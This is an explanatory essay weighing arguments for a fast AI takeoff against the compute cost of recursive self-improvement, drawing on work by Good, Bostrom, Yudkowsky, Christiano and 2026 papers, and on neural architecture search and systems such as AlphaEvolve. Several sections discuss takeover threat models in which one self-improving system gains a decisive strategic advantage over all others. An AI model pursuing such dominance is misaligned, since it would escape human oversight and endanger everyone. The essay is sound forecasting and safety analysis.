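# Fast takeoff and the compute cost of recursive self-improvement

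## What the dispute is about

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some researchers expect it to be very short, because AI systems that can do AI research would help build successors that are better at that research. The first developer to start this process might pull ahead of every rival within months or less. Other researchers agree that AI can help improve AI but doubt that it would happen so fast. They argue that improving a learning system takes a great many training experiments, and that the computing power for those experiments can grow only as fast as people build chip factories and power stations. On that view, progress would be slow enough for competitors and governments to keep up.

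The dispute mixes three claims: that AI systems can improve AI systems in a way that compounds, that the compounding would be fast, and that it would leave one system dominant over all others. People often defend or attack the three together, although someone can accept the first and reject the other two, or reject only the last.

### From Good's machine to recursive self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good made the founding argument in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined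 to guess at their principles.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument depends on repetition. A first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Good gives no figure for how much better each system would be, how long each round would take or what it would cost, so "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give two reasons the explosion might not follow even after machines can do the research. New ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the process may lack a necessary input such as computing power or data. Good also compared machines with people, and his argument has no premise about one machine outrunning other machines.

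Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who began writing on the subject around 2000, turned Good's argument into a programme for building such a system. He imagined a "seed AI", made from the start to understand and rewrite its own design, and called this process recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues think the term plausibly originated with him. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that such a system gets better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. A chess program that practises until it wins more games has improved. If it also found a better way to practise, and used that to find a still better one, it would be improving recursively.

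Later writers have both broadened and narrowed the term "recursive self-improvement". Ord includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon run out, while some reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The broad sense is the useful one for this dispute. It covers any process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building their successors. By this definition, recursive self-improvement has arguably begun, and Ord lists minor examples, such as using AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. But we can infer very little about speed from the fact that a process meets this definition. To discuss speed, Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter notion, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such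 as human researchers or chips.

### How fast is "fast"?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definitions of takeoff speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), based on the time from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his three categories: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The categories matter because the length of a takeoff limits what people could do during it. Nobody could pass a law or build a competing system in a few days. Two years would be enough time for both, but not for much trial and error.

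Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson popularised another word, "foom", for the event that Yudkowsky expected and Hanson doubted. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay, quotes a passage from the debate in which "fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "foom" means becoming far smarter than anything else around. The second definition combines speed and dominance in one word, which probably caused some of the later confusion.

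In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the disagreement differently, as one between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous acceleration spread over many actors. He also proposed a test that does not require measuring intelligence. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. For example, takeoff is slow if output doubles between 2030 and 2034 and again during 2035, but fast if growth looks ordinary until 2034 and output then doubles within a year.

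Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be much faster than recent growth. At 3 per cent a year, close to the recent rate, world output takes about 23 years to double; doubling in four years needs growth of about 19 per cent a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of past output for anything faster than Christiano's slow takeoff, meaning a doubling in some number of years with no earlier doubling in four times as many. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled within four thousand years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are sparse. By this measure, even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. This suggests that fast takeoffs are unusual, though estimates of Neolithic output are rough and two cases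 are not much evidence.

These definitions can give opposite labels to the same future. A three-year transition from human-level AI to superintelligence is moderate for Bostrom, may be slow for Christiano if weaker AI systems have already transformed the economy, and would seem very fast to a government official. The term "takeoff speed" is also ambiguous, and the slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates how fast AI capabilities improve from how fast their impact on the world grows. Capabilities could improve rapidly inside one company for months before economic statistics changed.

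People now often use "fast" to mean under a year, which is much looser than Bostrom's minutes to days. Both uses concern whether others have a chance to respond, so the most useful definition of a fast takeoff is one that is too short for others to respond. No single number of months fits that definition, because different actors need different amounts of time. A rival company with similar chips and staff might copy an advance in a few months, while a legislature may need years.

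### The inner and the outer loop

The objection from computing power depends on how learning systems improve, which meta-learning helps explain. Meta-learning means learning or searching for a better way to learn, rather than learning one task. It has two nested loops.

Training a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits can involve an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a program shows the network labelled images and adjusts the network's internal connections after each batch. Someone has to choose how large the adjustments should be. If they are too small, learning is slow, and if they are too large, the network keeps overshooting and never settles. The outer loop searches for a good size. It picks a value, runs the whole inner loop to get a single number, the final error rate, and then picks another value. If one training run takes an hour on one chip, trying twenty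 values takes twenty chip-hours.

Suppose someone wants to improve the search itself. Comparing five methods of choosing the next value, with twenty trials each, takes a hundred chip-hours. Chance affects every training run, so a careful researcher runs the comparison three times, which takes three hundred chip-hours. Each level of learning to learn multiplies the compute needed for the level below. The benefit can multiply too, because a better search method may be useful in thousands of later projects, and a small trial on digits may predict the results of a large run on something else. Among other things, the two sides disagree about how often small trials predict the results of large runs.

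In most AI development, human researchers have run the outer loop, in which they propose a change to the training method, train a model with it and judge the change by the result. In recursive self-improvement, the resulting models take over more and more of that loop. Zhang and colleagues use the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between "weak" and "strong" forms. In the weak form, a system optimises performance inside a fixed framework, as when a program searches for a better network design by a method that never changes, and returns diminish. In the strong form, the method of improvement improves as well. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form. Their judgement concerns systems that improve themselves without outside help, and it leaves open how much a mixed team of people and AI systems could speed up.

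### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

AI developers use compute, or computing power, in three ways. Training compute goes into the final training run that produces a model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs that test ideas, most of which never reach a product. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they answer customers' questions or work as automated researchers. All three draw on much the same chips, so a developer that runs a million automated researchers has fewer chips left for the experiments those researchers want to run. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories often use a large part of their compute for experiments, and they name experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks.

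How capable a model a developer can train depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a new method reaches the same result with half the compute. As a simple measure, Cunningham and colleagues use the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency in seven years, or one every nine months. They acknowledge that the measure is narrow. Prediction error does not directly measure usefulness, and some improvements help more at large scale than at small.

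The compute-centric slides define effective compute as physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency is worth as much to a training run as doubling the number of chips. The fast-takeoff side's most direct answer to the objection about slow chip supply is therefore that a developer can still make progress with the chips it has. If AI systems find the algorithmic improvements, that progress might accelerate and sustain itself. Self-sustaining acceleration from better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips, is called a software intelligence explosion. But finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments.

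### The argument from compute, step by step

The last of the three claims involves a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete dominance over all others. Having the best model or the largest market share falls far short of this. An AI system could also cause a catastrophe without gaining such an advantage, for example if it were destroyed in the catastrophe.

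The case against a fast takeoff led by one system then runs in six steps, and each raises a question of its own.

1. Improving a learning system requires testing changes. Nobody can tell reliably from a description of a training method how well it will work. The experience of people who have built meta-learning systems bears on this, and so does the possibility that a much better researcher would need far fewer tests.
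2. Tests cost compute. They plainly do, and what matters is whether more AI researchers can make up for limited compute, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller scale.
3. Compute grows slowly. New factories and power supplies take years. This constrains progress much less if software gains can sustain themselves on existing chips, which depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply.
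4. So gains in capability come slowly. Here the generation time counts, meaning the time needed to go once around the loop from one AI system to the improved one that does the next round of research. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research are a partial check.
5. So rivals and institutions keep pace. Whether they do depends on how close together developers are when the process begins, and on how quickly ideas spread between them.
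6. So no single system dominates. The question is what a lead in self-improvement is worth, in military or economic power, to whoever holds it.

The first three steps are premises about research and hardware. Each later "so" relies on a further, unstated premise. The argument fails if any of these premises is false, but that wouldn't settle whether the others are true.

In the first hypothetical case, the argument fails at step 4, but its conclusion in step 6 still holds. Four developers get automated researchers within a few weeks of one another, compute turns out to be a weak constraint, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every month at all four. The takeoff is fast by almost anyone's definition and governments have no time to react, but none of the four developers can dominate the others.

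In the opposite case, which is easier to overlook, compute is the constraint that the sceptics describe and takeoff lasts three years. If one company or state owns most of the world's advanced chips, its rivals can understand all its ideas and still be unable to run the experiments. They also cannot catch up quickly by buying chips, because chips are slow to make. Scarce compute slows the leader down but can also protect its lead, so here the first four steps are true and the last may well be false.

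Speed still affects the size of a lead. Ord worries that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. If efficiency doubles every nine months, a rival that follows the same path six months later trails by a factor of about 1.6. If it doubles every month, the same six-month delay leaves the rival behind by a factor of 64. A rival that could accept the smaller gap might not be able to tolerate the larger one.

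## The case for a fast takeoff led by one system

Good did not say how much better each machine would be than the machine that designed it, and the modern case for a fast takeoff starts from that question. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system with more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms can do more thinking, and it can use that thinking to find still better computers and algorithms. The return is the amount of further improvement that each improvement produces.

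Suppose one unit of improvement makes a system good enough to find k further units. If k is 0.5, the first unit leads to half a unit, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two. If k is 0.9, the total approaches ten. If k is above 1, every round is larger than the last, and growth continues until k falls or the system reaches a physical limit. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where a very small change in the number of neutrons each fission sets off determines whether the reaction dies away or keeps growing.

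Nobody can measure k directly, so Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the history of chess programs, computer chips and the human brain. He has used the chip argument since the 1990s. For decades, engineers whose own brains ran at a constant speed doubled the speed of computers about every two years. If the engineers were programs running on those computers, the first doubling would still take two years. They would then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of thinking would take one year, then six months, then three, and all the later doublings would fit within four years of the start. This schedule ignores chip factories, which don't build faster just because the designers think faster. It also assumes that late doublings need no more thought than early ones. In 2013 Yudkowsky made a more cautious proposal, that each side should write its return curve as a formula and state which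 historical observations would refute it.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom wrote the same idea as a fraction in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

The reading group in *Superintelligence 6* defined optimisation power as the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Once the system can do the research itself, the effort grows with the system's intelligence, and the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes. The table assumes that optimisation power is proportional to intelligence and that the first doubling of intelligence takes a year.

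| Recalcitrance, each time intelligence doubles | Effort that each doubling needs | Months that successive doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | The same every time | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| Stays constant | Twice as much every time | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Doubles | Four times as much every time | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

The top row covers the chip engineers. In the bottom row, a system keeps improving itself forever, but at a slowing rate. Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way, so the formula is useful for organising the argument but can't settle it.

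Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A project might lack only one insight and leap ahead once it found it. There might be a "content overhang", in which a system that reached human-level reading ability could take in most of what people have ever written within weeks. There might also be a "hardware overhang" if the right software came late, when the chips to run a great deal of it already existed. Bostrom also suspects, following Yudkowsky, that people misjudge the scale of intelligence. The gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks large to us, but it may be tiny next to the gap between a mouse and either of them. A system that took years to approach the human range could then cross it very quickly.

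One participant in *Superintelligence 6* thought this case was weak. The participant argued that the content and hardware overhangs are one-off events and that the world has probably used them up already, so the argument for speed has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power. The objection looks right about content, since developers have already trained language models on much of the public internet. It looks weaker about hardware, because a surplus of chips can reappear with every new model.

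Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff favors a single leader by comparing the length of the takeoff with the gap between competing projects, which is often some months. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins its own. If it lasts years, several projects will be going through it together. The argument for one dominant system therefore relies on the argument for speed, and on rivals not starting almost level.

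### Chimpanzees and people

Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains but have much the same parts, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. Yet people have built cities and reached the Moon, and the survival of chimpanzees now depends largely on what people decide. Yudkowsky argues that this shows a modest change in a mind's design can bring an enormous change in what it can do. Natural selection also produced this change without foresight, and a competent engineer ought to do better.

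Yudkowsky also takes the continued growth of hominid brains as evidence that the marginal return on brain size was rising, presumably because the wiring was improving at the same time. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection should enlarge a brain only while the extra tissue adds more to fitness than its energy use takes away. He warns against treating brain size as a direct measure of how intelligence scales.

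Christiano replies in *Takeoff speeds* that natural selection hardly favoured technology or science in chimpanzees, so it is no surprise that they are bad at both. People have a much smaller advantage over them in the abilities that selection did favour in chimpanzees. Once selection began to favour toolmaking and learning from others, many easy gains were available, and human abilities improved rapidly. AI developers have been optimising for usefulness all along and make the easy gains as they appear, so their progress should be smoother.

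I think of the disagreement as turning on partial success.

Christiano's smooth curve requires half of an ability to be worth roughly half as much as the whole, so that developers notice it and build on it. If some ability is nearly worthless until it is complete, developers who optimise for usefulness could neglect it for years and then gain a great deal at once when they complete it. The comparison with chimpanzees cannot show which kind of ability AI research depends on.

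### Why scarce chips might not stop the leader

People who expect a fast takeoff know that experiments require compute, but they argue that present learning methods are very wasteful and cite the human brain as proof. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single advanced AI chip draws several hundred. A ten-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, whereas developers train language models on trillions.

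The gap in computation is probably large too. Developers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Estimates of the brain's equivalent computing rate differ by several powers of ten. At a middling estimate of 10^15 FLOP a second, a brain would perform about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in twenty years, roughly one eight-hundredth of the compute in a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

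The human genome has room for a learning method and some instincts but very little of what an adult knows, which counts against the objection that evolution had already done most of the training before the child was born. The genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, whereas a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) takes up about two terabytes. So the brain is good evidence that an inner loop can run on little compute. It is much weaker evidence that anyone can find such a loop with little compute, because evolution's outer loop ran for hundreds of millions of years over vast numbers of animals. Engineers can search with more foresight than evolution, but how much compute this would save them is disputed.

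The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom and Doom*, takes the brain argument furthest. He expects language models to fall short of full human-level ability and to be overtaken by a paradigm closer to the way the human cortex learns. He thinks the cortex uses a fairly simple general learning method that nobody has yet worked out, and that a system built on it would need far less training compute than a language model. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take zero to thirty person-years of research. A small team could do that much work in months. With so little research left, the takeoff would be sharp even without recursive self-improvement.

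If Byrnes is right, training would take so little compute that slow chip supply would hardly delay the leader or any rival who learned the method. The leader's only protection would be its secrecy and its head start. Byrnes's version therefore makes a fast takeoff more plausible, but one system would become dominant only if the takeoff finished before the method spread.

### Millions of copies

Other proponents of a fast takeoff expect language models, or their direct successors, to do the research. In their view, the hardware overhang returns with each new model, because training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the chips used for training can then run a great many copies.

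If a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, its chips perform about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP a second. Suppose the finished model has 10^12 active parameters, the ones it uses for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each active parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition, so generating a token takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP. The same chips can then generate about 29 million tokens a second. If each AI worker generates 10 tokens a second, including its reasoning, the chips can run about 3 million workers at once.

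The calculation is idealised. Chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when generating text than when training a model, because they spend much of the time fetching parameters from memory, and long documents slow them further. If the model had ten times as many active parameters, only a tenth as many copies could run. But copies can work around the clock, so three million of them would put in the hours of more than 12 million people on a 40-hour week.

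A copy also counts as a researcher only if it can do a researcher's job. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI already had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Even fully competent copies might have trouble working together. The economist Phil Trammell, whose July 2026 report appears in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, argues that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and combine the results.

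Running the copies also uses chips that experiments need. Suppose the developer splits its chips evenly between the two. Half would run about 1.5 million copies, and the other half could complete a trial one thousandth the size of the original training run in just under five hours. The copies would then share about five such trials a day. They could run far more trials at a smaller scale, or think harder about which five to run, but by this calculation the leader would still have much more capacity to think of ideas than to test them.

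### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent recent statement of the case. Its more than twenty authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who had earlier modelled a software intelligence explosion. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that they wrote in a personal capacity.

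Chan and colleagues argue that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that this could compress years of progress into months or less. Part of their evidence is Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. These are the company's figures about its own models. If they are roughly right, they count against Byrnes's expectation that language models will stall first, although Chan and colleagues include new paradigms among the software advances that automated researchers might find.

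Their estimate of the workforce is similar to the copies calculation. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day and one researcher's daily work at about 500,000 tokens, which gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. By the same measure, the chips in the copies example would support about 5 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much compute to run as today's systems.

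The projection that drew most attention, of the pace of progress after full automation, uses estimates of the return to research, r, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from historical data in three subfields of AI. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If r matches the averages of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, a figure between the top and middle rows of the table for Bostrom's formula. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

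Chan and colleagues say this holds only if r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears. For two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent range for r includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The historical data also come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so they probably overstate what r would be with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, so the true value could be higher.

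Training time is also a difficulty, because the ninth doubling in the projection would take about two weeks, while frontier training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could improve one model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, or train more efficiently, but they admit that it is unclear how much either would help. They call the evidence on compute for experiments mixed. The limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether this is the case.

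Coverage for the public has conveyed less of this caution. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, first wrote that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, and only later that the authors consider one far from certain. Researchers are also more divided than the list of signatories suggests. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

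Chan and colleagues make weaker claims about dominance than Yudkowsky or Bostrom. They warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, applies the warning to modest leads in AI capability generally. But in their paper, Chan and colleagues also allow that the spread of technology to other actors could preserve existing checks on power, and they do not forecast that one system will prevail.

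## The case that compute makes self-improvement slow

Millions of AI researchers would think of new training methods much faster than anyone could test them. Sceptics of a fast takeoff think that testing, more than a shortage of ideas, would limit how quickly AI improves.

Yudkowsky's seed AI would have been easier to improve than a neural network, because an edit to its code could change how it thought as soon as the new version ran. A neural network's abilities are in its parameters. People write a fairly short training program, and a very long computation then sets those parameters. A better training program doesn't produce a more capable network until someone runs that computation. Some useful changes, such as faster code for running a finished model, don't require retraining, but a new learning method does.

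### What a search costs

The cost of an outer loop is roughly a product:

cost of the search = number of candidates × cost of one trial

A developer whose full training runs use 5 × 10^26 FLOP and last 100 days would need 5 × 10^29 FLOP to test 1,000 candidate learning methods at full scale. Running the tests one after another on the same chips would take about 274 years. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the price of a run by multiplying the chip-hours it needs by a rental price. If each chip is an Nvidia H800 that reaches 35 per cent of its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour, both within their ranges, one run costs about $800 million and the search about $800 billion. That is about the total value of all the compute deals that Anthropic named in its filing, as counted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows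 most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Some of those deals run into the 2030s.

If the developer tests each candidate at a thousandth of the scale, a trial uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The whole search then uses as much compute as one full run and takes 100 days. The candidates are the same in both cases, so the dispute about how much compute the search needs is largely about how small a trial can be and still give the right result.

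The formula doesn't count the repeated runs needed to distinguish a real improvement from random variation. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many runs. Small gains are therefore almost impossible to find at full scale, and finding them takes a lot of compute even at small scale.

### From 800 chips to one

Neural architecture search is the best-documented attempt to automate the outer loop. An architecture is the layout of a neural network: how many layers it has, what each does and how they connect. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le used one neural network, the controller, to propose layouts for others. Their program trained a network with each proposed layout on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. It then adjusted the controller to make it more likely to propose layouts with high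 accuracy.

The program trained 12,800 layouts, 800 at a time on 800 graphics chips (GPUs). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that this took two weeks, which is about 269,000 GPU-hours, or at most 21 for each layout. The best layout misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test images, nine fewer per 10,000 than a similar network designed by people (3.74 per cent). Another human design in Zoph and Le's comparison did better, at 3.46 per cent. The search was more successful on a language task, where it clearly beat the previous best result.

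Later researchers made the search far cheaper.

| Search | GPU-hours | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | about 269,000 | 3.65% |
| NASNet | 32,400–43,200 | 2.65% |
| ENAS | under 16 | 2.89% |
| GDAS | 4 | 2.82% |

*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) describes NASNet, which reduced the amount of searching by looking for a small building block and stacking copies of it. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, then reduced the compute needed for each trial. They noticed that earlier searches trained every candidate to completion, recorded its accuracy and discarded its parameters. In their method, ENAS, every candidate is a route through one large network, and routes that overlap share parameters, so training one candidate partly trains many others. Dong and Yang (2019), in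 *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours*, presented GDAS, which replaced trial and error with gradient descent. Gradient descent uses each trial to calculate how to change the layout to reduce the error.

The amount of compute the outer loop needs is not fixed. The compute needed for a search fell by a factor of thousands in about two years, mainly because researchers found ways to judge a candidate with less compute. The table's ratios are rough because it mixes different chips.

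After NASNet, searches became cheaper, but the error of the networks they found hardly changed. Sharing parameters also works only among candidates that fit inside one prepared network, so such a search can find new arrangements of known parts but not new kinds of parts. People designed each improvement to the search, so the searches were not improving themselves.

### Searching for a learning rule

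In 2022 a team at Google tried to learn an optimiser, which is more general than a layout. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's parameters after each batch of examples. The team's optimiser, VeLO, was a small neural network, and they trained it by repeatedly changing its parameters slightly, using it to train other networks on many small tasks, and keeping the changes that helped. Each trial took little compute, but the full search took about 4,000 months of time on Google's AI chips, or nearly three million chip-hours.

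The team reported that VeLO was more than four times as fast as a tuned version of Adam, the standard optimiser, on half of 83 test problems. It did worse on networks much larger than those it was trained on. Fady Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO independently in 2023 and found that it still needed tuning for each problem and was no faster than competing optimisers at reducing training error. Sceptics expect this kind of result, in which a very large search on small tasks produces a rule that does not reliably help elsewhere.

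DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, was more successful. It searched for a rule that game-playing programs could use to learn from rewards. A neural network encoded the rule, and the search adjusted that network's parameters while many programs used it to learn 57 Atari games. The finished rule beat the best human-designed rules on those games and also worked on games outside the search. Google DeepMind reported that the search used about 600 million steps of play per game, equal to three ordinary experiments on each. Researchers usually run many more experiments than that before they settle on a new rule.

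DiscoRL took little compute partly because it used gradients to improve its learning rule. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to make to every parameter of the rule, so each trial provides far more information than in a blind search, which yields only a score. But the method works only if the rule is a smooth mathematical function and researchers can trace how a change to it affects the learning that follows. Tracing that effect is feasible over short stretches of a game but much harder over a 100-day training run.

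### Systems that leave the model's weights alone

The two best-known self-improving systems of 2025 used language models to suggest changes, but neither changed those models' weights (parameters). In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the language model Gemini rewrites a computer program, an automatic test scores the new version, and the system keeps the best versions as starting points for more rewriting. Google DeepMind could use around 100 compute-hours to test a candidate, though many tests needed much less. One result was a rule for scheduling jobs that recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. Another was a 23 per cent speedup of a piece of code used to train Gemini, which shortened the training by 1 per cent.

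That second result is a real case of an AI system helping to build its successor. Testing the new routine took little compute because anyone can time a multiplication routine without training a model. The 1 per cent gain is typical of such changes, since a faster routine speeds up only the part of the work it performs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, rewrites the code for the tools and instructions around a coding agent's language model, but leaves the model itself unchanged. The system proposes a change, tests the new agent on software problems, and adds it to an archive from which later changes can start. It tests weak versions on only a few problems, so most of the testing goes to promising ones. One run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or around four hours and $275 a round. The share of problems solved rose from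 20 to 50 per cent.

More than doubling a success rate for $22,000 is a good bargain, even though the weights stayed fixed. Better tools can make the same model a more productive researcher, but some abilities are beyond what any tools can bring out of it, so this kind of improvement probably runs out unless new models arrive.

None of these systems tested a new way to pretrain a frontier language model (the main stage of training, on huge amounts of text). AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine made changes that needed no retraining, and DiscoRL trained programs that are tiny by current standards. They show that parts of the outer loop can take little compute, but the part that takes the most, testing new pretraining methods, remains.

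### Evolution as the extreme case

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 how much computation evolution used to produce human intelligence. She assumed that an average of about 10^21 animals were alive at any time since nervous systems appeared, most of them as simple as small worms. If each nervous system performed about 10^4 FLOP a second, together they performed about 10^25 FLOP a second, or around 10^41 FLOP over roughly a billion years.

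That total is 200 trillion times the compute of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run. No developer could pay for such a search, and the estimate covers only the animals' nervous systems. A simulation would also have to include their bodies and surroundings.

However, the figure is a poor guide to how much compute engineers need. Evolution learned very little from each trial, because an animal's life affected selection only through its surviving offspring, and most selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Cotra gave the evolution estimate only about a tenth of the weight in her forecast of AI progress. The figure still gives a sense of how large the gap in the brain argument is. Anyone who expects AI researchers to find an equally good learning method quickly is assuming that understanding can replace nearly all of evolution's search.

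### Three meanings of meta-learning

People use "meta-learning" for processes with very different costs, and both sides sometimes apply the cost of one to another.

A blind search over learning rules has to spend compute on a full set of trials for every candidate. Evolution is the purest example, and the early architecture searches were close to it, although their controller learned which layouts to propose. If recursive self-improvement had to work this way at frontier scale, the compute objection to fast takeoff would be decisive.

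In-context learning takes much less compute. A language model can often do an unfamiliar task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Pretraining is the outer loop, in which the model learns to predict text and also acquires a general ability to pick up patterns from what it reads. The developer trains this ability only once, so the compute is spread over every task the model handles. Suppose a model with 10^12 active parameters took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and handles a billion tasks a day for 100 days, at 10,000 tokens each. Training then averages 5 × 10^15 FLOP per task, a quarter of the 2 × 10^16 FLOP needed to run the model on the task.

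The compute needed for meta-learning limits how fast a model's in-context learning improves, though it hardly limits how widely the model can use the ability it already has. Making a model better at in-context learning generally requires more training. What the model learns from a prompt is lost when the prompt is gone, unless someone stores it in notes or trains it into the weights.

AI researchers who redesign training are the case that matters most for a fast takeoff. They can read earlier results, work out why a method failed and discard most bad ideas without a trial. If one idea in a hundred works, testing every idea takes about a hundred trials per success. Better judgement that raises the rate to one in ten would cut that to about ten. Even a researcher with excellent judgement would want a test or two before committing $800 million to a new method, so the number of trials never falls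 to zero.

The compute objection is therefore weaker against AI systems that do research than against blind search, but it still applies. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because algorithmic progress also needs compute for experiments. How far that gap can close depends on how much extra thinking can replace experiments.

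### How developers divide their compute

Most of the compute that developers use for research and development (R&D) goes to work other than the final runs that produce their models, which suggests that trials are a major expense. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only around 10 per cent of it went to the final training runs of released models. The estimate relies on investor documents that journalists had seen, which included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over the years.

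Later figures from other developers are similar. Using the disclosures of two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026, Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, although each company spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI had. Anthropic's filing doesn't separate final runs from other R&D compute, but Tom's Hardware calculated from it that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

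The other 90 per cent covers experiments, generating training data, basic research and training models that the company never releases. The figures measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

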